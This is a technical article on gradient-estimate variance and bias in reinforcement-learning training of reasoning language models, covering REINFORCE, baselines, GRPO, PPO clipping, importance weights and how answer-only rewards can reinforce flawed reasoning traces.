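# Variance in policy-gradient training of reasoning models, and corrections by importance weights and soft gates

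## What is a policy-gradient update over reasoning traces?

Policy-gradient training is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns through trial and reward. AI developers use it to improve language models' reasoning. The model gets a question and writes out its working and an answer, and a program or a second model scores the result. The training software then changes the model's weights so that high-scoring text becomes more probable and low-scoring text less so. The direction of that change is a gradient, which in principle is an average over every response the model could have written. There are too many possible responses to enumerate, so the software estimates the average from a few samples per question, and the estimate is noisy. Clipping, masking and gating are meant to reduce the noise, but they make the estimate somewhat wrong on average.

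### The language model as a policy

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given a question $x$ and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole response $y=(y_1,\dots,y_T)$ is therefore a product:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)\;\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x,\,y_1)\;\cdots\;\pi_\theta(y_T\mid x,\,y_{<T})$$

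Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. The letter $\pi$ stands for *policy*, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. A *trajectory* is one complete sampled response. In a reasoning model, it consists of the *reasoning trace* (the text between the question and the final answer) followed by the answer.

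The reward $R(x,y)$ is a single number. For mathematics it usually comes from a program that compares the final answer with a reference answer and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Such a program ignores the trace. A response that reaches the right number through a wrong step earns 1, and a sound derivation with a copying error in its last line earns 0. Training aims to maximise the expected reward,

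$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_y\big[R(x,y)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means an average: the inner one runs over responses $y$ drawn from the policy $\pi_\theta$, the outer one over the training questions $x$. With rewards of 0 and 1, $J$ is simply the model's accuracy on those questions, averaged over the randomness of its sampling.

### The REINFORCE gradient

To improve $J$, the software needs its gradient $\nabla_\theta J$, the list of numbers that gives, for each weight, how fast $J$ rises as that weight rises. Take one question $x$ and write the expectation as a sum over all possible responses. The weights affect only the probabilities, so

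$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_y R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

This form is no use for sampling, because the terms no longer carry probabilities in front of them. The log-derivative identity puts the probabilities back. The derivative of a logarithm is $\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi/\pi$, so $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, and

$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

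The vector $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction to move the weights to make response $y$ more probable, and the reward sets how far to move. The logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, so the vector splits into one term per token, $\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$. The same reward multiplies every term, so a useful step and a useless one in the same trajectory get equal credit. The update doesn't require differentiating the reward, so a crude answer-checker can supply it.

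Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, named this family of updates REINFORCE. The paper dealt with small networks of random units, but one of its cases, an episode of many steps with one reward at the end, has the same structure as a reasoning task. Williams proved that the *average* update, with one learning rate for all weights, points along the gradient of expected reward, but the theorem does not guarantee this for any single update.

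### Monte Carlo estimates, bias and variance

A Monte Carlo estimate replaces an average over all possibilities with an average over random draws. Here the software samples $N$ responses to a question and computes

$$\hat g=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}R(x,y_i)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x).$$

A fresh set of samples would give a different $\hat g$, so the estimate is itself a random quantity, and two properties describe its quality. Its *bias* is the difference between its average over many repetitions, $\mathbb{E}[\hat g]$, and the true gradient $g$. Its *variance* is the average squared distance between $\hat g$ and $\mathbb{E}[\hat g]$, in other words its scatter. The *mean-squared error*, the average squared distance from the truth, combines them:

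$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat g-g\rVert^2=\lVert\mathbb{E}[\hat g]-g\rVert^2+\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat g-\mathbb{E}[\hat g]\rVert^2 .$$

Suppose a toy model has one weight $\theta$ and answers correctly with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The derivative of the log-probability is then $1-p$ for a correct answer and $-p$ for a wrong one, and the true gradient of accuracy is $p(1-p)$. At $p=0.1$ that gradient is 0.09. An estimate from one sample equals 0.9 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.09, but its standard deviation is 0.27, three times the true gradient. Averaging $N$ independent samples divides the variance by $N$, so 64 samples reduce the standard deviation to about 0.034.

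Halving every single-sample estimate biases the average, which drops to 0.045, but reduces the mean-squared error from 0.073 to 0.020. This uniform scaling is equivalent to using a smaller learning rate. Useful corrections shrink some samples and leave others unchanged, so they trade bias for lower variance in a way that a smaller learning rate can't.

In their survey *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019) prefer unbiased gradient estimators because standard theory then guarantees that training converges. They say biased estimators can also be useful but require more care. They want low variance because it allows larger steps, and so potentially fewer of them.

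### Baselines and advantages

With rewards of 0 and 1, plain REINFORCE raises the probability of right answers and makes no update for wrong ones. The usual remedy is to subtract a reference value $b$, the *baseline*, from the reward. The difference $A=R-b$ is the *advantage*, which is positive for a response that scored above the baseline and negative for one that scored below it.

Subtracting a constant leaves the expected gradient alone, because the term it adds averages to zero:

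$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=b\sum_y\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

Probabilities sum to 1 whatever the weights are, so the derivative of their sum is zero. The argument still holds if $b$ varies from question to question, but not if $b$ depends on the response whose reward it adjusts.

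The variance, however, can change a great deal. In the toy model at $p=0.5$, the estimate without a baseline is 0.5 or 0 with equal probability. With $b=0.5$, the estimate is 0.25 for both correct and wrong answers, so its variance is zero. The wrong answer gives a positive estimate because its advantage and derivative are both negative. Average reward is a natural baseline, but it can increase the variance. At $p=0.9$, it raises the standard deviation in this example from 0.03 to 0.24. The variance-minimising baseline is an average that weights each reward by the squared size of its log-probability gradient.

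### The group-relative advantage of GRPO

Where should the baseline come from? Older practice trained a second network, the value model, to predict the reward from a partial response. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, pointed out that the value model is typically about as large as the policy, and that it is hard to train when only the last token receives a score. Its replacement, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of $G$ responses to the same question and compares them with one another:

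$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, $\bar r$ is the mean of the group's $G$ rewards and $s$ is their standard deviation. Every token of response $i$ gets the same advantage $A_i$. If one of eight responses is correct, its advantage is about 2.65 and the other seven get about −0.38 each. If four of the eight are correct, the correct ones get +1 and the others get −1.

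The group mean doesn't strictly follow the rule about baselines, because it includes the reward being adjusted. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows that multiplying the mean-centred reward by $G/(G-1)$ gives exactly the advantage that comes from averaging only the *other* responses, which is unbiased. So the group mean only rescales the expected gradient and leaves its direction unchanged. Dividing by the standard deviation is a bigger problem, because it gives more weight to questions that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. Lambert reports a proposal to drop the division for that reason, but also notes that this would give less weight to a lone success on a very hard question, which may be an especially useful signal for training.

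When all the rewards in a group are equal, comparing them provides no training signal. If a model answers correctly one time in ten, 43% of groups of eight responses contain no correct response. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) trains only on groups with at least one correct and one incorrect response.

*DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question and a learned reward model. Its 7-billion-parameter model improved from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH set. DeepSeek used GRPO again for its reasoning model R1, and *Reasoning Curriculum* credits the method's popularity to its efficiency and to R1's success. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) still uses the same advantage formula as its basis, but omits the original's penalty for drifting from a reference model. *Bridging SFT and RL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes GRPO's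 gradient as low in bias and high in variance, and finds it especially noisy when the group is small.

### Importance sampling and off-policy training

So far we have assumed that the model being trained generates the responses. Large training systems often keep two copies of the model: a *sampler* that generates responses and a *trainer* whose weights are updated. Training is *on-policy* when both copies assign the same probabilities to responses and *off-policy* when those probabilities differ.

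The sampler's policy and the trainer's policy differ for two reasons. The first is *policy lag*, in which the sampler holds older weights, either because the trainer takes several steps on one batch or because the two run in parallel and the sampler falls behind. The second is *engine mismatch*. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Stable Asynchrony* that numerical and hardware differences between sampling and training software cause a discrepancy even without lag.

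Importance sampling corrects for the difference. To find the average of a quantity $f$ under a distribution $\pi$ using draws from another distribution $\mu$, weight each draw by the ratio of its probabilities:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[f(y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,f(y)\right]$$

Suppose only two responses are possible, A with reward 0 and B with reward 1. The sampler produces A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, while the trainer assigns each a probability of 0.5. The trainer's expected reward is 0.5, but a plain average over the sampler's output is 0.2 in expectation. Each response's weight is its trainer probability divided by its sampler probability, which gives $0.5/0.8=0.625$ for A and $0.5/0.2=2.5$ for B. The weighted average is then $0.8\times0.625\times0+0.2\times2.5\times1=0.5$, which matches the trainer's expected reward.

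Weighting increases the variance. One weighted draw is either 0 or 2.5, with a variance of 1, compared with 0.25 for a draw taken directly from the trainer. The sampler must also give some probability to every response that matters, because no weight can correct for a response that never appears.

For language models, $\pi$ is the trainer, $\mu$ is the sampler, and $\pi/\mu$ is the *off-policy ratio*. The ratio can be computed for each token or for a whole trajectory, where it is the product of the token ratios.

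### The clipped objective of PPO

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to take several gradient steps on each batch, to get more out of expensive data. With nothing to restrain them, such steps can move the policy destructively far. Their method, PPO, maximises

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big],\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

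Here $\rho_t$ is a token's off-policy ratio, $A_t$ is its advantage, and the clip function limits the ratio to a band around 1. Schulman and colleagues suggest $\epsilon=0.2$, which gives a band from 0.8 to 1.2. The update raises the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with negative advantage, but once a token's ratio has moved past the edge of the band in the desired direction, that token no longer contributes to the gradient.

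The minimum makes the rule one-sided, so it limits large ratios only when the advantage is positive. If the ratio is 1.5 and the advantage is +1, the objective is the smaller of 1.5 and 1.2. It stays at 1.2 even if the ratio rises further, so the gradient is zero. If the advantage is −1, the objective is the smaller of −1.5 and −1.2, which is −1.5, and the gradient still lowers the token's probability at full strength.

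On seven simulated robotics tasks, clipping at 0.2 gave an average score of 0.82, while the same objective without clipping averaged −0.39. Scores were scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The policies were tiny networks, so the results are weak evidence about language models.

GRPO uses its group-relative advantage in PPO's clipped objective. At the first step on a fresh batch, every ratio is 1, apart from any mismatch between the inference and training engines, so both PPO and GRPO reduce to REINFORCE with an advantage. *DeepSeekMath* took only one step per batch, so clipping had no effect.

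### Three meanings of a "low-likelihood trajectory"

Much of the work on noisy gradients proposes to give unlikely trajectories less influence. The phrase covers three different quantities.

A trace may make the reference answer improbable. The *answer likelihood* is the probability that the model gives the reference answer after a given trace. Dividing this probability by its average over traces gives the *answer-likelihood weight*.

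The trajectory may instead be improbable under the trainer. Raw probability is a poor measure of this because it shrinks with length. A thousand tokens, each with probability 0.9, have a joint probability of about $10^{-46}$. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) averages the log-probability over tokens so that long and short responses are comparable.

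Or the trajectory may have a low off-policy ratio, meaning it is much less probable under the trainer than under the sampler. The ratio only compares the two probabilities, so the trajectory may still be quite common under both models.

Invented numbers for three short traces show how freely these come apart:

| Trace | Answer likelihood | Probability under trainer | Probability under sampler | Off-policy ratio |
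|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar method with an arithmetic slip | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Rare but correct argument | 0.95 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Correct argument, now less common under the trainer | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The answer-likelihood weight and the off-policy ratio are easy to confuse because both are ratios of probabilities and both average 1 over the samples they apply to. But the answer-likelihood weight would give the trace with the arithmetic slip almost no weight, while the off-policy ratio leaves it at full weight. The last trace has an off-policy ratio of 0.25 because the sampler produces it four times as often as the trainer would. The ratio corrects for this oversampling and doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning.

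## How can an update from one sampled trace reinforce poor reasoning?

REINFORCE's gradient estimate is correct only on average, so any single update can make a poor trace more probable. One cause is sampling noise, which more samples or a better baseline can reduce. The other is that the reward usually depends only on the final answer, which no amount of sampling corrects.

### Two traces and one parameter

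Suppose a model has only two ways to answer a question. The good trace earns a reward of 1 and has probability 0.2, and the poor trace earns 0.5 and has probability 0.8. A single parameter $\theta$, a logit, sets the good trace's probability, just as it set the chance of a correct answer in the toy model. The derivative of the log-probability is therefore 0.8 for the good trace and −0.2 for the poor one, and the expected gradient without a baseline is

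$$0.2\times1\times0.8+0.8\times0.5\times(-0.2)=0.16-0.08=0.08.$$

The expected gradient is 0.08, which is positive, so on average training favours the good trace. However, a single sample gives 0.8 one time in five and −0.1 the other four times, so four updates in five make the poor trace more probable. The average is positive only because the rare steps towards the good trace are eight times as large. The variance of the single-sample estimate is $0.2\times0.8^2+0.8\times0.1^2-0.08^2=0.1296$, which gives a standard deviation of 0.36, four and a half times the expected gradient.

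The poor trace earns a positive reward. Without a baseline, REINFORCE raises the probability of any sampled trace with a positive reward, and it does this most often for the traces the model already tends to write. Increasing the batch size helps, but slowly. With a batch of eight, the update still points in the wrong direction if all eight samples are the poor trace, which happens 17% of the time. The errors can also compound. With a learning rate of 1, one poor sample raises the poor trace's probability from 0.80 to 0.816, which makes the next sample slightly more likely to be poor.

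Subtracting the mean reward, 0.6, gives the good trace an advantage of 0.4 and an estimate of 0.32. The poor trace has an advantage of −0.1 and an estimate of $-0.1\times-0.2=0.02$. Both estimates are positive, so an update from either trace makes the good trace more likely. The average estimate is still 0.08, but the variance falls to 0.0144, a ninth of its previous value.

### Wrong signs in small groups

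That calculation used the true mean reward, which is unknown during training. GRPO estimates it from a handful of responses, and the estimate can be far off. If a question has a true mean reward of 0.4, a trace that scores 0.2 is below average and should become less probable. But if the only other response in its group scores 0.05, the group mean is 0.125 and the trace gets an advantage of +0.075. GRPO then divides this by the group's standard deviation, which is also 0.075, so the advantage becomes +1. In any group of two with unequal rewards, the better response gets +1 and the other gets −1, even if both are bad.

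An update with the wrong sign on one trace can still raise the expected reward, because it also lowers the probability of the trace that scored 0.05. If each trace has its own logit, this happens unless the trace that scored 0.2 is more than 1.75 times as probable as the one that scored 0.05.

*MC-GRPO* (Kim, 2026) measures how often advantages computed from small groups have the wrong sign. Kim sampled 128 responses to each of 250 questions, treated the sign of each advantage relative to all 128 as correct, and recomputed the signs within random subsets of two, four and eight responses. Across three pairings of model and benchmark, errors were most common in subsets of two and four. To test whether such errors matter, Kim trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on the GSM8K word problems in groups of eight and flipped the sign of a random fraction of advantages. Accuracy fell steadily as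 the fraction rose, and flipping 5% of signs lowered it by about 4%. Random flips are probably more harmful than natural errors, though, because a noisy baseline gives the wrong sign mostly to traces whose rewards are close to the mean.

Kim's remedy is to sample one extra response and use the group's median reward as the baseline, because one outlier moves a median less than a mean. In groups of four, this raised GSM8K accuracy from 81.3% to 84.0%. Sampling the extra response but keeping the usual mean baseline gave 80.4%, so the extra response alone did not explain the gain. In groups of eight, the median made almost no difference (84.5% against 84.6%). A theoretical drawback is that with graded rewards, the expected update no longer follows the gradient of mean reward, because the median depends on the response whose reward it adjusts, and not in the simple proportional way that the mean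 does.

With rewards of 0 and 1, a group mean can distort the size of an advantage but not its sign, because in a group with both outcomes a correct response always scores above the mean and a wrong one below it. (Kim's GSM8K reward had three levels: 0, 1.5 and 2.) *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses groups with at least one success and one failure, the only ones that produce an update. On questions that the model usually fails, these groups contain more successes than is typical, so the baseline is too high. If the model succeeds one time in ten, a correct response in a mixed group of eight gets an average advantage of 0.79 instead of 0.9, and a wrong one gets −0.17 instead of −0.1. On easy questions the baseline is too low, so wrong answers get too small a penalty.

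Yang and colleagues conclude that models learn too little from hard questions, but this doesn't quite follow. As they note, the group mean is unbiased when the average includes groups whose rewards are all equal. Those groups contribute zero, so leaving them out multiplies a question's expected update by a constant and cannot change its direction. Their method gives hard questions more weight and improved results on five mathematics benchmarks, but the gains may come more from practising on hard questions than from removing a bias.

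### Long traces and rare successes

Real traces have thousands of tokens, and each one adds to the noise. Write $s_t=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$ for the gradient of one token's log-probability and $S=\sum_t s_t$ for the sum over the trajectory. Given the tokens before it, each $s_t$ averages zero, for the same reason that a constant baseline adds no bias. The cross terms between positions therefore average zero too, and

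$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert S\rVert^2=\mathbb{E}\sum_t\lVert s_t\rVert^2 .$$

If a trace has ten times as many equally uncertain tokens, the average squared length of its summed token gradients is ten times as large. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares this growth to a random walk. The final reward then multiplies the entire sum, including the gradients of tokens that had no bearing on the answer, which add only noise.

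Token count is only a rough guide to this noise. A token that the model was almost certain to write has a gradient close to zero, so a long stretch of routine algebra may add less noise than a single uncertain choice between methods. In their training data, Li and colleagues found that responses of the same length varied widely in total squared gradient, and that longer responses could have a smaller total than shorter ones in the same group.

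Rare success also makes the gradient estimate noisier relative to the true gradient. In the toy model with 0/1 rewards and no baseline, the standard deviation of a one-sample estimate, divided by the true gradient, is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, where $p$ is the success rate. This ratio is 3 at one success in ten, about 10 at one in a hundred, and about 32 at one in a thousand. At one in a hundred, it takes 99 samples to reduce the standard deviation to the size of the true gradient. GRPO with groups of eight would find no correct response in 92% of its groups on such a question. Zhu and colleagues avoid wasting these groups by training the model to imitate a trace written by a stronger model whenever every response fails.

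Variance in the *rewards* is useful because responses in a group can be compared only when their rewards differ. For 0/1 rewards, this variance is $p(1-p)$, which is largest when half the responses are correct. In *MMR1*, Leng, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore pick training questions partly by their reward variance. They also prove that the expected gain from one step is at least proportional to this variance, but the proof assumes that the squared gradient is too.

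### The baseline that minimises variance

Which baseline gives the least noise? The variance of the estimate $(R-b)S$ is its average squared length minus the squared length of the true gradient. The true gradient doesn't depend on $b$, so it is enough to minimise $\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)^2\lVert S\rVert^2\big]$. Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives

$$b^*=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\lVert S\rVert^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert S\rVert^2\big]},$$

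the average reward weighted by squared gradient. Leng and colleagues call the plain mean reward optimal, but that is true only if reward and gradient size are unrelated.

In the two-trace example they are closely related. The good trace's derivative is four times as large as the poor one's, so its reward gets sixteen times the weight per sample. Allowing for the probabilities,

$$b^*=\frac{0.2\times0.64\times1+0.8\times0.04\times0.5}{0.2\times0.64+0.8\times0.04}=0.9 .$$

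With this baseline, the good trace gives $0.1\times0.8=0.08$ and the poor one gives $-0.4\times-0.2=0.08$. Both estimates equal the true gradient, so the variance is zero. A model with billions of weights can't reach zero variance, but the baseline should still fit best where an error would do the most damage.

Li and colleagues take this down to single tokens. Their optimal token baseline is

$$B_t=\frac{\mathbb{E}[G_t\,W_t]}{\mathbb{E}[W_t]},\qquad W_t=\sum_{j=1}^{t}\lVert s_j\rVert^2,$$

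where $G_t$ is the reward still to come at position $t$. For a task with one reward at the end, $G_t$ is simply that reward. The weight $W_t$ adds up the squared gradients so far, so the baseline changes along the trace even though the reward doesn't. Suppose a group has one correct and one wrong response. By token 100 the correct one has accumulated a weight of 10 and the wrong one 30, so the baseline is $10/40=0.25$ and the correct response's advantage at that token is 0.75. By token 600 the weights are 60 and 40, the baseline is 0.6 and the advantage is down to 0.4.

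Computing every $\lVert s_j\rVert^2$ exactly would need a separate backward pass for each token. Li and colleagues replace it with a quantity that the trainer can get from the probabilities it has already computed:

$$\hat w_t=1-2\,\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})+\sum_v\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})^2,$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. For a token with probability near 1, this is near zero. If two tokens are equally likely, it is 0.5 for either, and if the model picks a token with probability 0.1 over one with probability 0.9, it is 1.62.

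The derivation does not fully justify calling the formula "optimal." The exact solution involves products between the gradients at every pair of positions, and to simplify it Li and colleagues assume that gradients within a trace point in similar directions. This cannot be true on average, because those products average exactly zero under the model's own sampling. They also assume that the rest of each trace will add about the same weight. The formula is best seen as a plausible rule of thumb, and the evidence for it comes from the experiments.

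Those experiments trained Qwen3-8B-Base to solve mathematics problems directly and Qwen2.5-7B to solve them with the help of Python code, using groups of 16. The table gives each method's best score during training, in per cent, on two years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).

| Baseline | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024, with code | AIME 2025, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
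| Group mean (GRPO) | 31.4 | 25.3 | 27.6 | 18.5 |
| One optimal baseline per question | 33.1 | 30.1 | 30.6 | 21.2 |
| Optimal token baseline | 37.3 | 30.3 | 41.5 | 28.1 |

Much of the difference comes from the token baseline keeping training stable. In the other runs, the gradient suddenly surged and performance collapsed, within about 100 steps for most methods that used code. With this baseline, groups of four did about as well as groups of 32 and used 66% fewer tokens in total, or 68% fewer with code. The evidence is limited because each AIME has only 30 questions, and on AIME 2025 without code the token-level version barely beat the simpler one. Li and colleagues also give an off-policy version, which includes the off-policy ratio in the weights.

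### Correct answers from flawed traces

Even with a perfect baseline, training would still reward bad reasoning that ends in a right answer, because every token in the trace, including the mistakes, gets credit for the answer.

The reinforcement of poor reasoning is partly due to ordinary noise. A step that makes failure more likely gets undeserved credit whenever its trace happens to succeed, but it appears more often in traces that fail, so its average credit is negative, which becomes clear with more samples. But an invalid step that doesn't reduce the chance of a right answer gets as much credit on average as a valid step, and more samples only make the estimate of that credit more precise.

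Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that training can favour sound reasoning even when the reward depends only on the final answer. Let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the chances that a sound trace and a flawed trace, respectively, end in the right answer, and let $p_c$ be the proportion of sound traces. The mean reward is $p_c\alpha+(1-p_c)\beta$. In a large group, before division by the standard deviation, sound traces get an average advantage of $(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)$ and flawed ones get $-p_c(\alpha-\beta)$. Training therefore favours sound reasoning as long as it leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does.

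The theorem treats all flawed traces as one class, however, and they differ. Invented numbers show what that can hide:

| Kind of trace | Share of samples | Chance of right answer | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.30 | 0.90 | +0.34 |
| Flawed and usually wrong | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.36 |
| Jump to a remembered answer | 0.20 | 0.95 | +0.39 |

Flawed traces overall succeed 41% of the time and have an average advantage of −0.15, as the theorem requires. Yet training reinforces jumping to a remembered answer more than it reinforces sound reasoning. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training can reinforce such habits when a bias from pre-training happens to produce the right answer.

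Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, found flawed solutions with correct answers in every model family and benchmark they examined. Human annotators checked solutions step by step for skipped reasoning, faulty logic, miscalculation and misunderstood concepts, but could ignore small slips that did not affect the answer. Sampling more solutions and choosing the best did not reduce the problem. The automatic judges in the study, including GPT-4o, were poor at spotting the flaws.

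Later work has mostly relied on stronger automatic judges, which makes larger samples possible. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used Qwen3-32B as the judge in *FAPO* and found flaws in 20–40% of the correct responses from three open models. Such figures depend on how strict the judge is. They also found that several smaller judges flagged trivial matters such as unsimplified fractions.

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), four annotators classified solutions that reached the correct answer through flawed reasoning. The solutions came from a 4-billion-parameter model trained on answer rewards alone. The most common flaw was applying an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by a quantity that might be zero. Another was the "miracle step", where the correct answer appears after a derivation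 that doesn't lead to it. To see where such answers come from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any working and collected its 64 most probable answers. The correct one was among them for 83% of the miracle-step problems and 63% of the problems with other flaws. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model had memorised some answers.

In 2025, stronger models also sometimes reached correct answers through flawed reasoning. Mang and colleagues assembled 32 questions on which every correct answer from their small model had rested on bad reasoning. GPT-5's solutions were flawed on 4 of the 29 questions it answered correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro's on 8 of 27, and o4-mini's on 12 of 25. These rates are not typical, because the questions were chosen to provoke this failure.

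It is less clear whether training on answers reduces the proportion of flawed traces. When Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its accuracy rose steadily, but about 30% of its correct responses continued to contain flawed reasoning. At that rate, an increase in accuracy from 40% to 60% would raise flawed but rewarded responses from 12% to 18% of all responses.

Wen and colleagues report more encouraging results from comparing Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning. Their metric, CoT-Pass@K, counts a question as solved only if at least one of $K$ responses has both a correct answer and a sound trace, as judged by several passes of an 8-billion-parameter model. When only answers were scored, the original model caught up with the trained one if both had many attempts. On CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and 2025, the trained model stayed ahead up to 1,024 attempts. There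 was little difference on two easier benchmarks and none on a set with many physics problems. When they repeated the training, the share of correct answers with sound traces began to rise in the first few steps, but rose slowly. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of those responses still contained flawed reasoning.

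The two results come from different models and judges, but they may be compatible. Ding and colleagues found that flaws are most common on questions the model seldom gets right. As training progresses, the model answers more of those questions correctly, so the overall share of flawed traces among correct answers could stay level even while reasoning on each question improves.

Mang and colleagues trained a second model to score each whole solution against a marking scheme written for that problem, and used its score as the reward. This reduced miracle steps from 175 to 50. With 1,024 attempts per question on AIME 2024, the share of questions with at least one fully sound solution rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the marking schemes and judged the final solutions, which could have inflated the improvement, although a manual check found no sign that it favoured the new model.

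When Ding and colleagues penalised responses that reached the correct answer through flawed reasoning as heavily as wrong answers from the start of training, the model eventually did better on AIME 2024 but improved more slowly at first, because early in training a flawed route is often the only one that reaches the answer. Their final method gives these responses a reward of 0, halfway between the +1 for a sound solution and the −1 for a wrong answer. In a group where most responses fail, 0 is above the average reward, so the update makes the flawed responses more probable. Once most responses succeed, 0 falls below the average and the update makes them less probable. A soft quality gate instead leaves the reward unchanged and shrinks the update.

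## How should a trace be weighted by the likelihood it gives the answer?

An answer-checker scores a trace by the one answer that the model happened to write after it. If the training data includes a reference answer, the trainer can measure the trace more finely by appending that answer and computing its probability, the answer likelihood, in a single pass. A trace that makes the right answer 90% likely can then count for more than one that makes it 2% likely. If training maximises the log-probability of the answer, the correct weight is the trace's answer likelihood divided by the average answer likelihood over all traces. That average is hard to estimate because the trainer has only a handful of samples.

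### The trace as a hidden variable

The data contains questions and answers but not the reasoning between them. Statisticians call an unobserved quantity of this kind a *hidden* or *latent* variable, and they sum over all the values it could take. Write $z$ for a trace, $a$ for the reference answer and $\ell(z)=\pi_\theta(a\mid x,z)$ for the answer likelihood. The model's probability of giving the reference answer by any route is

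$$P=\pi_\theta(a\mid x)=\sum_z\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\,\ell(z)=\mathbb{E}_z[\ell(z)],$$

so $P$ is the average answer likelihood over the model's own traces. The gradient of $\log P$ is $\nabla P/P$, and the log-derivative identity behind REINFORCE turns $\nabla P$ into an average over samples:

$$\nabla_\theta\log P=\frac1P\sum_z\nabla_\theta\big[\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\,\ell(z)\big]=\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\frac{\ell(z)}{P}\big(\underbrace{\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)}_{\text{trace term}}+\underbrace{\nabla_\theta\log\ell(z)}_{\text{answer term}}\big)\Big].$$

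The trace term raises the probability of the trace, and the answer term raises the probability of the answer given that trace. Both are multiplied by the answer-likelihood weight $w(z)=\ell(z)/P$, which averages 1.

This factor is an importance weight. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a trace *given* that the answer turned out to be $a$ is

$$\pi_\theta(z\mid x,a)=\frac{\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\,\ell(z)}{P},$$

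and dividing by $\pi_\theta(z\mid x)$ gives $w(z)$. The draws come from the model's ordinary traces, and the target is this second distribution, the *posterior*, which favours traces consistent with the answer. Suppose half of a model's traces make the answer 80% likely and the other half make it 20% likely. Then $P$ is 0.5, the weights are 1.6 and 0.4, and the posterior consists of 80% good traces and 20% poor ones.

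A trace can be consistent with the answer even if its reasoning is unsound. For example, a trace that jumps to a remembered answer can give that answer a likelihood near 1, so the weight favours it just as an answer-checker does. The weight is also not an off-policy ratio, because it differs from trace to trace even when the sampler and trainer are identical.

### When one trace has to estimate the average

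Suppose the trainer samples one trace per question and uses it both to compute the gradient and to estimate $P$. The estimate is then the trace's own answer likelihood, $\ell(z)$, so the weight is $\ell(z)/\ell(z)=1$ however good or bad the trace is. The trace term reduces to $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)$, whose expectation is zero for the same reason that a constant baseline adds no bias.

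Four traces with different answer likelihoods show the difference. Their mean is 0.4.

| Answer likelihood | Ratio to the group mean | Weight under the one-sample estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2.25 | 1 |
| 0.60 | 1.50 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 0.08 | 0.20 | 1 |

Dividing the answer's likelihood under each trace by the group mean puts 94% of the weight on the two traces that make the answer likely. The one-sample estimate weights the trace that gives the answer a 2% probability as heavily as the one that gives it 90%.

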